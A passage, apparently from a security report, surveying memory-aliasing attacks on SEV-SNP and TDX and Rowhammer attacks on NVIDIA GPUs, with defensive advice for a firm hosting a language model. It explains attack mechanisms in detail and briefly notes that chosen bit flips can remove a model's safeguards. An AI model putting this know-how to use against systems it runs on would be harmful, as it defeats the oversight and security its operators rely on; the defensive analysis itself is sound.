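SEV-SNP records each frame's owner and guest address in an ownership table, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table. The table has one 16-byte entry for every 4 KiB frame of physical memory. A server with 4 TiB of memory has about a billion frames, so its table takes 16 GiB.

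The hypervisor still manages its own translation table and can swap frames 900 and 901. But when the inference server requests guest frame 2 and the translation leads to frame 901, the processor detects that frame 901 belongs to guest frame 3 and stops the access. The entries also prevent the hypervisor from writing directly to a guest's frames.

The hypervisor needs to hand out memory, so AMD gives it an instruction that makes a limited set of changes to the table. For example, the hypervisor can offer a new page, which the guest then has to accept. The hypervisor has to send requests for more sensitive changes to AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip that runs AMD's signed firmware.

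On TDX, Intel's signed module manages the translation table for private memory, and the processor encrypts that table with the guest's key. The module checks each of the hypervisor's requests to add or remove pages. In its default mode, *logical integrity*, TDX also stores information with the data in memory to mark which memory is protected. An optional mode, *cryptographic integrity*, adds a 28-bit authentication code to each block, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing.

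### Two addresses for one memory cell

Both designs check addresses, which works only if every physical address maps to its own memory cells. The processor determines how much memory is installed by reading a small configuration chip on each module, the SPD chip. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, this mechanism is about 30 years old, and manufacturers often implement it carelessly.

Kaspersky's *BadRAM* describes what happens when somebody rewrites the chip on a 32 GB module so that it reports 64 GB. The processor now uses addresses up to 64 GiB, which need one more bit than the module has cells for. The module ignores that bit. An access to 37 GiB therefore reaches the same cells as an access to 5 GiB, because the two addresses differ by exactly 32 GiB. This is *aliasing*. (A real server spreads addresses over several modules, which makes the arithmetic messier but does not change the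 result.)

Suppose the firm's prompts are at 5 GiB. The ownership table lists the guest as the owner of that frame, so the processor blocks the hypervisor's access. But the table has a separate entry for the frame at 37 GiB, which no guest owns, so the hypervisor can read and write the firm's prompts through that address.

An attacker who can access protected memory through an alias sees only ciphertext, but can save a copy and put it back later, and the old data will decrypt correctly at its original location. The attacker can also use an alias to change entries in the ownership table, which makes remapping possible again.

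De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues built this attack, disclosed it in December 2024 and published it in *BadRAM* (2025). Their equipment cost about $10, and they needed access to the memory module only once. They could corrupt and replay a guest's encrypted memory and forge its attestation. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3015* lists AMD's EPYC 7003 and 9004 processors as affected and describes two routes that don't require physical access. If the module's manufacturer left the configuration chip unlocked, an attacker who fully controls the host's software or controls updates to the boot firmware can rewrite it.

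AMD accepted the report and, in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, rates the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, at 5.3 out of 10. On EPYC 9004 processors, the fix needs both the August 2024 platform firmware and the October 2024 SEV firmware. The minimum SEV firmware version with the fix is 0x16 (22 in decimal), and the firm should require at least that version in the attestation report. Newer attestation reports also include a flag showing that the processor has looked for aliases since its last reset and found none. The firm's policy should require this flag.

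Intel's current server protections already had a defence against remapping. According to *Rogue Memory*, a trusted firmware module checks protected memory for aliases at start-up, and metadata stored with the data tracks which addresses are protected.

### Tampering that begins after start-up

A check at start-up helps only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. In 2025, much of the same team disclosed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer on the memory bus. During start-up, the interposer passes every signal through unchanged, so the processor finds no aliases. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

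The attack costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The attacker needs brief access to the motherboard and control of the host. The attack works on servers with DDR4 memory, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it broke both SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX. On SEV-SNP, the researchers could corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The result was worse on SGX, where Intel (2025) acknowledges that they could read and write protected memory at will.

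Neither AMD nor Intel treated this as a flaw to fix. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigation because the attack is outside its published threat model. Intel stresses that the researchers assumed an attacker with direct access to the hardware.

The servers the firm is considering use DDR5 memory, whose redesigned command format makes this kind of aliasing impractical. That looked like a real improvement for about a year, until *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) disclosed a DDR5 interposer that makes writes disappear. The interposer causes an error on the command bus, which makes the module discard the write, and suppresses the alert that would have notified the processor. The next read then returns the old data.

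The parts for the interposer board cost $159 per system when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and development. Someone can install the board in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs from software. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including TEE.fail, could only observe memory traffic. They also had to slow the memory down, so they were easier to notice than this board, which runs at full speed.

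Dropped writes turned out to be enough to take over TDX's translation tables. When the host gives a guest a new table, Intel's module fills it with empty entries. If those writes never arrive, the table keeps whatever the memory held before, which the attacker can prepare in advance. The attacker does this to a guest of their own, which can then reach any physical address in the machine. The researchers used this access in two ways:

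- **Reading another guest:** They corrupted the victim's settings until debug mode came on, which had a 50 percent chance of working at each attempt. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation status did not change.
- **Forging attestation:** They overwrote the launch measurement of their own guest with that of a legitimate one. Intel's module then signed a valid report for a guest that could run any backdoor they liked.

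Cryptographic integrity stops the attack on another guest because the attacker's changes would carry the wrong authentication codes. It does not stop the forgery, in which the attacker's guest changes data encrypted under its own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, although the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX.

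### Errors in setting up the ownership table

The attacks above need either altered hardware or an unlocked module. Another group, at ETH Zurich, has repeatedly broken SEV-SNP using only software, by interfering with the ownership table before it is ready.

The table is too large to keep on the chip, so AMD stores it in ordinary memory. Some of its entries cover the frames that hold the table itself, which prevents the hypervisor from writing to them. This protection does not work until those entries exist, so during set-up AMD's security processor writes the first entries while temporary barriers block the main processor cores from accessing the table's memory.

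RMPocalypse, which Schlüter and Shinde published in October 2025, exploits a gap in those barriers. The barriers block writes on the way to memory, but not writes waiting in a processor cache. According to the accompanying website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), the hypervisor can leave a write in the cache until set-up ends and the barrier at the memory controller is lifted. The write then reaches the table without passing either the old check or the new one. A single eight-byte write is enough to compromise the whole table.

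The researchers used the flaw to switch on debug mode in a running guest, forge attestation, insert code and restore old register contents, and every attempt succeeded. The flaw affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives its severity as 6.0 out of 10. AMD has released fixes (The Hacker News, 2025).

Four related attacks followed between April and November 2026. They all exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, memory and other parts. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that malicious boot firmware could change the fabric's routing rules so that the security processor's writes never reached the ownership table. The security processor then reported a successful set-up even though part of the table was still blank. The group's website,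 XCA, describes the other three in *BreakFAST* (2026), *Staleus* (2026) and *Mior* (2026).

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong | AMD's identifier or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | A delayed write alters the ownership table | CVE-2025-0033 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | The security processor's writes to the table get lost | CVE-2025-54510 |
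| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | The security processor changes protected settings on the attacker's behalf, including those of the IOMMU | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | The security processor reads outdated data, and its own updates get overwritten | CVE-2025-54509 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | The security processor sets up the table in the device's memory instead of main memory | SEV firmware of August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

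Mior shows that fixes have been specific to individual attacks. An obvious remedy for Fabricked is for the security processor to read back what it has written. The Mior researchers believed it already does this, so they redirected its writes to a graphics card that could return the expected values. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). It also worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, which stops the hypervisor from reading even a guest's encrypted memory. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but did not test them.

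XCA traces these attacks to a design from before confidential computing, when everyone trusted the boot firmware and the hypervisor to configure the fabric. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted, yet they can still change much of the configuration. XCA also doubts that anyone can test or verify all the interactions between dozens of components. After four separate flaws in one year, there are probably more.

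Nobody has shown an equivalent attack on TDX. Staleus cannot apply to it because TDX does not rely on a separate security processor in the same way. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's checks but gave up because Intel does not document them, so the lack of a known attack is weaker evidence of TDX's security than it seems.

### What each defence stops

Start-up alias checks add almost no overhead and defeat BadRAM, including the versions that need no physical access. They can't detect an interposer that begins aliasing memory only after start-up. Every server should have these checks, and on AMD servers a renter can verify that they are in place through the attestation report.

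*Locked module data* prevents software from rewriting the configuration chip, but some manufacturers still omit the lock. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes the Download More RAM attack, in which a script doubles the reported size of some consumer modules and uses the resulting aliases to defeat protections in Windows. A lock does not stop someone who can replace the module, so the alias check is still needed.

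*Physical security* is the only one of these defences that works against interposers today. A provider can lock the racks, record who opens them and inspect the memory sockets. It has to inspect new machines too, because an attacker could install an interposer before delivery. The firm can read the provider's audit reports but can't inspect the sockets itself.

*Integrity protection* detects altered or moved data, but not old data that was once valid. When DDRop discards a write, the old block and its old authentication code stay in place and still match. To detect this, the processor needs *freshness*, a guarantee that each read returns the latest value written.

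### Why large servers gave up freshness

To ensure freshness, the processor keeps a counter for every 64-byte block of memory, increments it at each write and includes it in the block's authentication code. An old block then fails the check because its counter is out of date. The counters don't all fit on the chip, so most stay in main memory, where an attacker could replay them along with the data. A *freshness tree* solves this by protecting each group of counters with another counter one level up. The top of the tree stays on the chip, where an interposer can't reach it.

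The cost grows with the size of the memory. Suppose that each node of the tree takes 64 bytes and holds eight counters. A memory of *M* bytes then needs this many levels, rounded up:

levels = log₈(*M* / 64)

Intel's older design for client computers protected at most 512 MB, which takes a tree of eight levels. A server with 1 TiB needs twelve. With the top level on the chip, reading a single block could require seven extra memory reads in the small design and eleven in the large one. Writes have to update the counters along the same path. The tree also takes up 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + ..., or one seventh, of the size of the protected memory. For 1 TiB, that is about 146 GiB, not counting the authentication codes for the data itself.

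Vendors therefore dropped the tree when they extended protection to whole servers. *When Memory Lies*, a talk by the BadRAM researchers, explains that with weaker encryption, protection depends entirely on the access checks. If an attacker gets around them, the encryption does not detect replayed data.

The slowdown a tree would cause on a real server is hard to predict. The processor's caches would already hold the counters needed for most reads, and the worst case is eleven extra reads. A large database that reads from scattered addresses would probably slow down a lot. The firm's language model might not, because its weights pass through main memory only during loading and the heavy traffic afterwards stays inside the GPU. A processor could also use the tree only for translation tables and control pages. This should block the DDRop attacks on TDX described above, although an interposer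 could still make a guest read old copies of its own data. But the firm can't buy either version, since neither TDX nor SEV-SNP offers freshness.

### The dispute over physical attacks

The vendors have a reasonable case for excluding interposers. Data centres have guards and locks, an attacker has to visit each server, and a hardware defence would make every customer pay for protection against a threat that few of them face. If the firm mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator working remotely, the exclusion matters little.

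It is a poor answer for a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator decides who enters the building. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) acknowledges that the attacks need physical access but notes that enclaves are supposed to protect against that. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel a provider to cooperate. The brief visit that DDRop requires is not much of an obstacle in any of these cases.

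The argument about visiting each server also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker would need an interposer in every server that handles prompts to read all of them, but only in one server to steal the weights, because all the copies are the same. The interposer's parts cost $159, so a model that cost millions of dollars to train is an attractive target.

The vendors' position is not entirely consistent either. Morbitzer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that SEV was intended to protect memory from physical attackers as well as from the hypervisor. Wilke (2025), a co-author of BadRAM, also says memory encryption is meant to protect against physical attacks, and it does protect against simple ones, such as theft of a memory module. As described earlier, NVIDIA still counts memory-bus interposers among the basic attacks its customers should be safe from, but it leaves that protection to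 Intel and AMD, which exclude such attacks from their threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's list would think the whole system is covered.

So the exclusion is defensible as an engineering decision, but it contradicts the common sales claim that confidential computing removes the need to trust the provider.

### What the firm would lose

On the rented server, a successful attack exposes everything in the guest's main memory: prompts and answers as readable text, the key to the encrypted disk, the private key for customers' connections and the guest's session keys for the GPU. With the session keys, the host can decrypt what passes through the staging buffers. The weights are in the GPU's memory, which these attacks do not reach directly. But the GPU accepts commands from the guest, so an attacker who can write to the guest's memory could make the guest copy the weights out. Such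 an attacker could also change the model's standing instructions without stopping the service.

Forged attestation makes the theft simpler because, as with TEE.fail, a false guest can obtain the weight key without the host having to attack the real guest. Accepting only registered processors does not help if the registered machine has the interposer. The key service could be set to release the key only when the firm has ordered a start. This would help detect unexpected requests, but it is weak protection against theft because the provider could still start the false guest in place of the real one.

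TDX again looks like the better choice against a host that attacks through software. The firm should ask for cryptographic integrity, which is off by default, and find out how much it reduces speed. If only SEV-SNP is available, the firm should ask for the firmware that corrects every flaw in the table, and not assume the host is locked out until the server's manufacturer has delivered the update for Mior. It should also ask about Skyfall, which The Hacker News describes alongside Mior. Skyfall reads leftover register contents instead of remapping memory, and its discoverers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test guest.

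If the firm believes the provider itself might open the server, neither processor is good enough. The firm would have to run the model on hardware in a room it controls, or keep its most valuable weights off rented machines.

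## Protecting GPU memory and page tables from bit flips

The attacks on main memory need control of the host, altered hardware or both, but an ordinary program can exploit a weakness in GPU memory without special rights. If the program reads certain rows of memory often enough, bits change in neighboring rows, even when those rows belong to somebody else. This is *Rowhammer*, which researchers first described for ordinary memory modules in 2014 and first demonstrated on a discrete graphics card in 2025. By August 2026, a team had used it to gain root access to a host with both error correction and the IOMMU switched on.

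### How repeated reads change a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and tens of thousands of rows form a bank. To read a single byte, the chip has to open the whole row, and each opening drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks by itself, so the memory controller refreshes every row regularly. In GDDR6, the memory on many workstation and desktop GPUs, it does this at least once every 32 milliseconds. A bit flips if the chip opens neighbouring rows often enough between two refreshes.

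The number of row openings needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 for DDR3 memory and 10,000 for DDR4 in *GDDRHammer*, and they found a median of around 11,000 on most of the GPUs they tested. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) calculate in *GPUHammer* that a GPU can open rows in one bank about 500,000 times in a refresh period, so ordinary refreshing is far too slow to prevent flips.

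Manufacturers add defences inside the memory chip. The usual one, *target row refresh*, detects rows that are opened unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can evade it by opening many others. Manufacturers also keep its design secret, so buyers can't easily judge how well it works.

Two newer defences count row openings more thoroughly. With *refresh management*, the memory controller counts openings per bank and, at a set limit, pauses to give the chip time for extra refreshes. With *per-row activation counting*, the chip keeps a counter for every row, so it can detect a frequently opened row even when many others are also being opened. The industry standard for GDDR6 includes refresh management but does not oblige controllers to use it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which no processor with DDR5 memory issued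 the necessary commands.

### One bit in a weight

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, an Ampere-generation workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. With error-correcting code (ECC) turned off, they found eight bit flips spread across four memory banks. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect or correct some errors.

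Only eight bits flipped in about half a gigabyte, but one flip was enough to ruin a model. The researchers tested five image classifiers, whose accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percentage points. The largest drop, which Osborne described, was from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Random guessing would also score 0.1 percent on ImageNet, the usual test for such models, which has 1,000 categories.

The damage comes from the way computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and for ordinary numbers its value is:

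value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

The number 0.5 has the exponent 14, or 01110 in binary, because 2^(14 − 15) is one half. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Each layer of a network adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. One product that is 65,536 times too large dominates the sum, and the error passes to every later layer.

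Most other flips do much less. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which no user would notice. A flip at a random place in 16-bit weights has a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. That bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2, so only a flip from 0 to 1 does the damage. This is also the more common direction. On one A6000, Hu and colleagues counted 347 flips from 0 to 1 and 32 from 1 to 0.

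Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Compressing weights to four-bit integers helps somewhat, because each weight can then take only 16 values. But groups of compressed weights usually share a 16-bit scale factor, and a flip there would distort the whole group.

GPUHammer's random bit flips only degrade a model, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can also remove a language model's safeguards. The Toronto researchers cite work that did so with at most 25 flips.

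### From damaged data to remapped memory

Unlike a corrupted weight, a corrupted page table can give an attacker unauthorized access. The GPU has its own page tables, one set for each program, stored in the same memory chips as the weights. The tables form a tree in which page directories at the upper levels lead to page tables at the bottom, whose entries give the locations of the data.

An entry contains a frame number and a few flags. Suppose that the pages are 4 KiB and an entry contains frame number 512, which means that the data starts at 2 MiB. Bit 8 of the frame number, counting from 0, is worth 256. If it flips, the frame number becomes 768 and the entry leads to 3 MiB instead. In general, flipping bit *b* moves the target by:

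distance = 2^*b* × 4 KiB

Flipping bit 8 of the page frame number in a page table entry shifts the physical address by 256 × 4 KiB, or 1 MiB. The program keeps using the same address, but it now reads and writes somebody else's memory. This remaps memory without any control of the hypervisor or the driver.

A bit flip becomes useful to an attacker when the altered page-table entry leads to another of the attacker's own page tables. The attacker can then edit that table with ordinary writes and point its entries anywhere in GPU memory, without any more flips. A single misdirected page would usually be useless otherwise, because the attacker can't choose what it contains.

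One of the flags, the *aperture*, indicates whether an address lies in the GPU's own memory or in the server's main memory. An attacker who can edit entries can change this flag too, and the GPU will then try to read main memory by DMA. Whether the read succeeds depends on the IOMMU.

### Three attacks in April 2026

Three groups published attacks of this kind within days of each other. NVIDIA's driver normally stores page tables apart from users' data, but all three bypassed this separation.

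Hu and colleagues conducted the broadest survey, testing 25 cards. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 Ampere A6000s, which shows that the Toronto group's result was not due to a single bad card. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte across cards of the same model. They found no flips on the eight RTX 6000 cards from the next generation, Ada. Only about 9 percent of the flips were in a suitable place for the attack, but once the researchers had found one, they needed an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of main memory.

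In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked a page directory instead of a page table. The altered directory entry points to a false page table that the attacker has filled in. The researchers also showed that consumer cards are vulnerable. Tom's Hardware reports that they found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, and 202 on an A6000, a professional card.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000, nine of them usable. After this search, they gained control of GPU memory in less than 20 seconds.

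| Attack | Cards with flips | What the flip changes | Reach into main memory | Does the IOMMU stop that? | NVIDIA's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000; none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada | An entry in a page table | All of it | Yes | Turn on ECC |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | An entry in the lowest page directory | All of it | Yes | No separate public reply known |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | An entry in a page table | The driver's shared buffers, and from there root access | No | It may update its 2025 notice on Rowhammer |

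The IOMMU blocks the last step of GDDRHammer and GeForge by restricting the GPU to permitted areas of main memory, but the attacker still controls all of GPU memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default, so the protection is often missing.

GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by staying within the memory that the IOMMU lets the GPU access. The driver and the GPU exchange messages in this memory, and the driver acts on the GPU's messages without checking them properly. A false message makes the driver overwrite its own memory, which gives the attacker root access. The next section covers such flaws. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver accepted unchecked values, and their method worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

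An attacker may not even need the host, because GPU memory contains enough of value. The GPUBreach team demonstrated three thefts or alterations on a GPU that several programs used in turn:

- They read the weights of a language model from a running inference server.
- They stole a complete secret key from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.
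- They changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while their speed changed by less than 7 percent.

The altered instruction is the most troubling for an operator because the weights are unchanged, so comparing them with a reference copy would not detect the change. The corrupted library also affects every model that relies on the instruction, whereas a flipped weight affects only one.

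All three groups assumed that ECC was off, as it often is. On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes 6.25 percent of the memory and slows some workloads by up to 10 percent, so these cards ship with it disabled. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off. Its table of conditions lists the attack as impossible with ECC on, so in April turning ECC on looked like a sufficient defense.

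### Why three flips can look like one

The ECC on these cards is meant to correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. The principle is easiest to see in a very small code that stores every bit four times. A 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. When the memory reads a block back, it goes by the majority:

| Flips | Stored | Read back | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0000 | 0100 | Change it to 0000 | Right |
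| Two | 0000 | 0110 | A tie, so report an error | Detected but not corrected |
| Three | 0000 | 0111 | Change it to 1111 | Wrong, with no alarm |

The two valid words differ in four places, so three flips in a stored 0 leave a block that looks exactly like a 1 with a single error. The correction then flips the last good bit, and a log would record one successfully corrected error.

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits but follow the same rule that any two valid words differ in at least four places. One flip therefore leaves a block closest to the right word, two can leave it halfway between two valid words, and three can leave it one flip away from a wrong word. In a longer code, some groups of three flips still cause an alarm because the result is more than one flip away from every valid word.

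NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from tests on an A6000 that it stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Eight check bits can correct every single flip and detect every double flip only if the block, including the check bits, has at most 128 bits. The inferred block would have 136, so either the real layout differs slightly or a few double flips could be mistaken for single ones.

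The error-correcting code was adequate as long as flips were rare. With a few dozen flips scattered over a bank, the chance that three land in the same 16 bytes is negligible, so an attacker needs thousands of times as many flips.

### GPUThor

In August 2026, the Toronto group published a way to produce them. They tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. The last column of the table includes the time needed to find a suitable flip.

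| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per GB | 16-byte blocks with two flips | Time to take over GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, 16 GB | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500, 20 GB | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000, 24 GB | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000, 48 GB | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 1.1 minutes |

The same takeover of the A6000 took almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method. The A5000 also had two blocks with three flips each, which ECC might have miscorrected.

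The researchers could test ECC itself only on the A6000, which they owned. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let customers turn ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. In the undetected case, three bits had flipped, and the GPU changed a fourth and counted the error as corrected, as in the four-copy code.

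The program that caused that one error kept running, and the researchers used the altered page-table entry to gain root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. They relied on the driver flaws from GPUBreach for the last step.

When the GPU detects an error, it stops all programs, but about 10 milliseconds too late. During that time, GPU kernels can still use the corrupted data, including a corrupted page table. The researchers judged 26 of the 94 detected errors suitable for an attack. Within the 10 milliseconds, they could reach the host only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach route takes too long. With it off, they needed less than a millisecond, and their root access survived the crash.

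The researchers ran the host attacks on a single-user machine and assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses through another leak. They needed about four days to find suitable errors on the card, although the final attack took less than two minutes. A single undetected error on one card is too little evidence to estimate how often such errors occur, but it does refute the claim that ECC prevents the attack. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's July 2025 notice, in which the company relied on the earlier GPUHammer tests to say that ECC mitigates the problem.

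An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task, because each detected error on these cards ends every running program and forces a reset. Under attack, the A6000 had about one such error an hour. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of GPU clusters found, the server is out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

### What the defences are worth now

ECC is still worth turning on. On an A6000, the search and takeover take about a minute without ECC, but with it the search alone takes days and produces errors that an operator can see. ECC uses 3 GB of that card's memory and slows it by up to a tenth. If the firm ran a test copy of its model on an A6000, with the weights compressed to 35 GB, the model would still fit in the remaining 45 GB and leave 10 GB for conversations. A firm that rents a GDDR6 card should check the setting itself, and should find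 another provider if the current one does not allow it to turn ECC on.

ECC should not be the only defence, and it is certainly not a reason to let untrusted users run code on the GPU. It also turns many silent bit flips into crashes, which is usually better, but not for a service whose main concern is availability.

The *IOMMU* should also be enabled. It confines GDDRHammer and GeForge to GPU memory and blocks the host attack that uses detected errors. It does not protect the weights, prompts and GPU code inside the GPU, and GPUBreach shows that its protection of the host depends on how well the driver checks the messages it receives.

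When a virtual machine has a passthrough GPU, the IOMMU confines the GPU to that guest's memory. The hypervisor normally maps all of an ordinary guest's memory for the GPU, so a hijacked GPU could read everything in the guest but not the host's memory. In a confidential guest that uses staging buffers, the GPU can reach only those buffers, but the guest would lose this protection if TDISP gave the GPU direct access to its private memory.

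*Driver patches* could close the known route past the IOMMU. GPUBreach proposes that the driver copy each message from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it before use, much as a careful virtio driver does with messages from the host. This would protect the host but leave GPU memory exposed. The driver could also keep page tables strictly apart from users' data, or put them in unpredictable places, which would make a takeover much harder, though an attacker could still damage weights. Hu and colleagues warn that the separation must follow the physical order of the memory rows, which differs from their address order.

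Turning off Unified Virtual Memory would hinder GPUBreach, but it isn't a reliable defense because some programs need the feature and GDDRHammer works with the driver's standard 2 MB pages.

Error counters are easy to monitor and would probably reveal a careless attacker. NVIDIA's management tool reports corrected errors, and the GPU also replaces a row with a spare after detecting an error it can't correct. Each bank has eight spare rows. A ninth such error in the same bank sets a failure flag, which happened within 18 hours in the GPUThor tests. The flag also qualifies the card for replacement under NVIDIA's policy, so a dishonest owner could deliberately trigger it on a working card to get a new one.

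An operator has to set the alarm for corrected errors at a low count. Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising. A patient attacker can also search for usable flips while avoiding most errors that would crash the GPU. The search still causes single flips, which ECC corrects and counts, so the first unusual rise is the best warning. The final miscorrected error adds only one to the count, no alarm can distinguish it from a harmless correction, and the attacker may need only seconds more once it happens.

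*Giving each tenant a separate GPU* removes the easiest victims, who are other tenants on the same GPU. GPUBreach works when tenants take turns on a GPU and when they use it simultaneously through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. Its researchers say the effect of Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a card in hardware, is unknown. A separate GPU still does not protect the host, because attacks on the host need only one unprivileged program with access to the GPU, such as one running in a compromised container.

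All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own GPU code. A remote user who can only send prompts cannot control which rows the GPU opens, or how often, without first breaking into the inference server. Restricting who can start GPU kernels is therefore the most useful measure on a vulnerable card. It works against every known variant, including any that defeats ECC more reliably than GPUThor.

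Newer memory has resisted bit flips in tests so far. Besides the survey's eight Ada cards, the GPUThor team tested several other models, including the L4, L40 and RTX 4090, and found no flips. But they examined only one gigabyte on each and used methods developed for the older workstation cards. They suggest that the newer chips may have different refresh defences that take a more sophisticated attack to defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all.

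The A6000's history is a reason not to rely on failed attacks as evidence that a GPU's memory is safe. In 2025, the best known method found eight flips in four banks of that model. A year later, a better method found 57,247, although the hardware had not changed. A failed attack may therefore reflect the limits of current methods as much as the memory's resistance to bit flips.

A lasting fix requires hardware changes that owners can't make to an existing card. The researchers recommend counting how often each memory row is activated, strengthening error correction, and using cryptographic codes to detect altered page-table entries.

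### High-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs

The firm's H100 or B200 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the chips on top of one another inside the GPU's package. The evidence for this memory is thin:

| Memory | What researchers have tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board | Direct control of the memory | Flips after about 20,000 openings |
| HBM2 in an A30 | GPUThor's methods, on 1 GB | No flips |
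| HBM2e in an A100 | GPUHammer's methods | No flips |
| HBM3 in an H100, HBM3e in a B200 | No test in any of the five GPU studies | Unknown |

The laboratory result shows that stacked memory is vulnerable in principle. A tester with direct control can choose every command the chip receives, but a program on a GPU has to work through caches, a memory controller and the chip's own defences. These seem to have protected the A30 and A100.

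Bit flips are also harder to count on these GPUs. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits* explains that the A100 and H100 have ECC inside the memory chips, which "likely masks single-bit flips". Testers do not see flips that the chip repairs before the data leaves it, so a count of zero may mean that no bits flipped or that they flipped one at a time. Only the second case would help an attacker. Researchers have already overcome ECC inside DDR5 chips, so its presence alone does not prove that these GPUs are safe from bit-flip attacks.

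NVIDIA does not treat its data-centre GPUs as exempt from Rowhammer. GPUBreach reports that the company's 2025 notice suggests several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. When data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards detect an error, they can stop only the program that encountered it and retire the damaged page, without resetting the whole GPU. This makes disruption harder, but a miscorrected error would still go unnoticed.

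No one has shown whether confidential mode helps, either. It prevents the host from starting its own kernels on the firm's GPU, so an attacker would have to attack from inside the guest. But the access controls that Gu and colleagues describe check who reads an address, and a Rowhammer attacker reads only permitted addresses. The GPU's ECC determines whether it would detect a changed bit in a neighbouring row.

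For the firm's service, a whole B200 remains a sensible choice. No one has demonstrated Rowhammer on it, no other tenant can run code on it, and remote users can only send prompts. The firm should confirm that ECC is on, forward the error counts to a system outside the guest, and treat any unexplained rise as a possible attack. Any GDDR6 workstation cards it uses for development need more caution. Nobody should run untrusted GPU code on these cards, even in a container, while they hold valuable weights or are in a machine that can access the production keys.

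## Preventing control-flow hijacking in GPU programs and drivers

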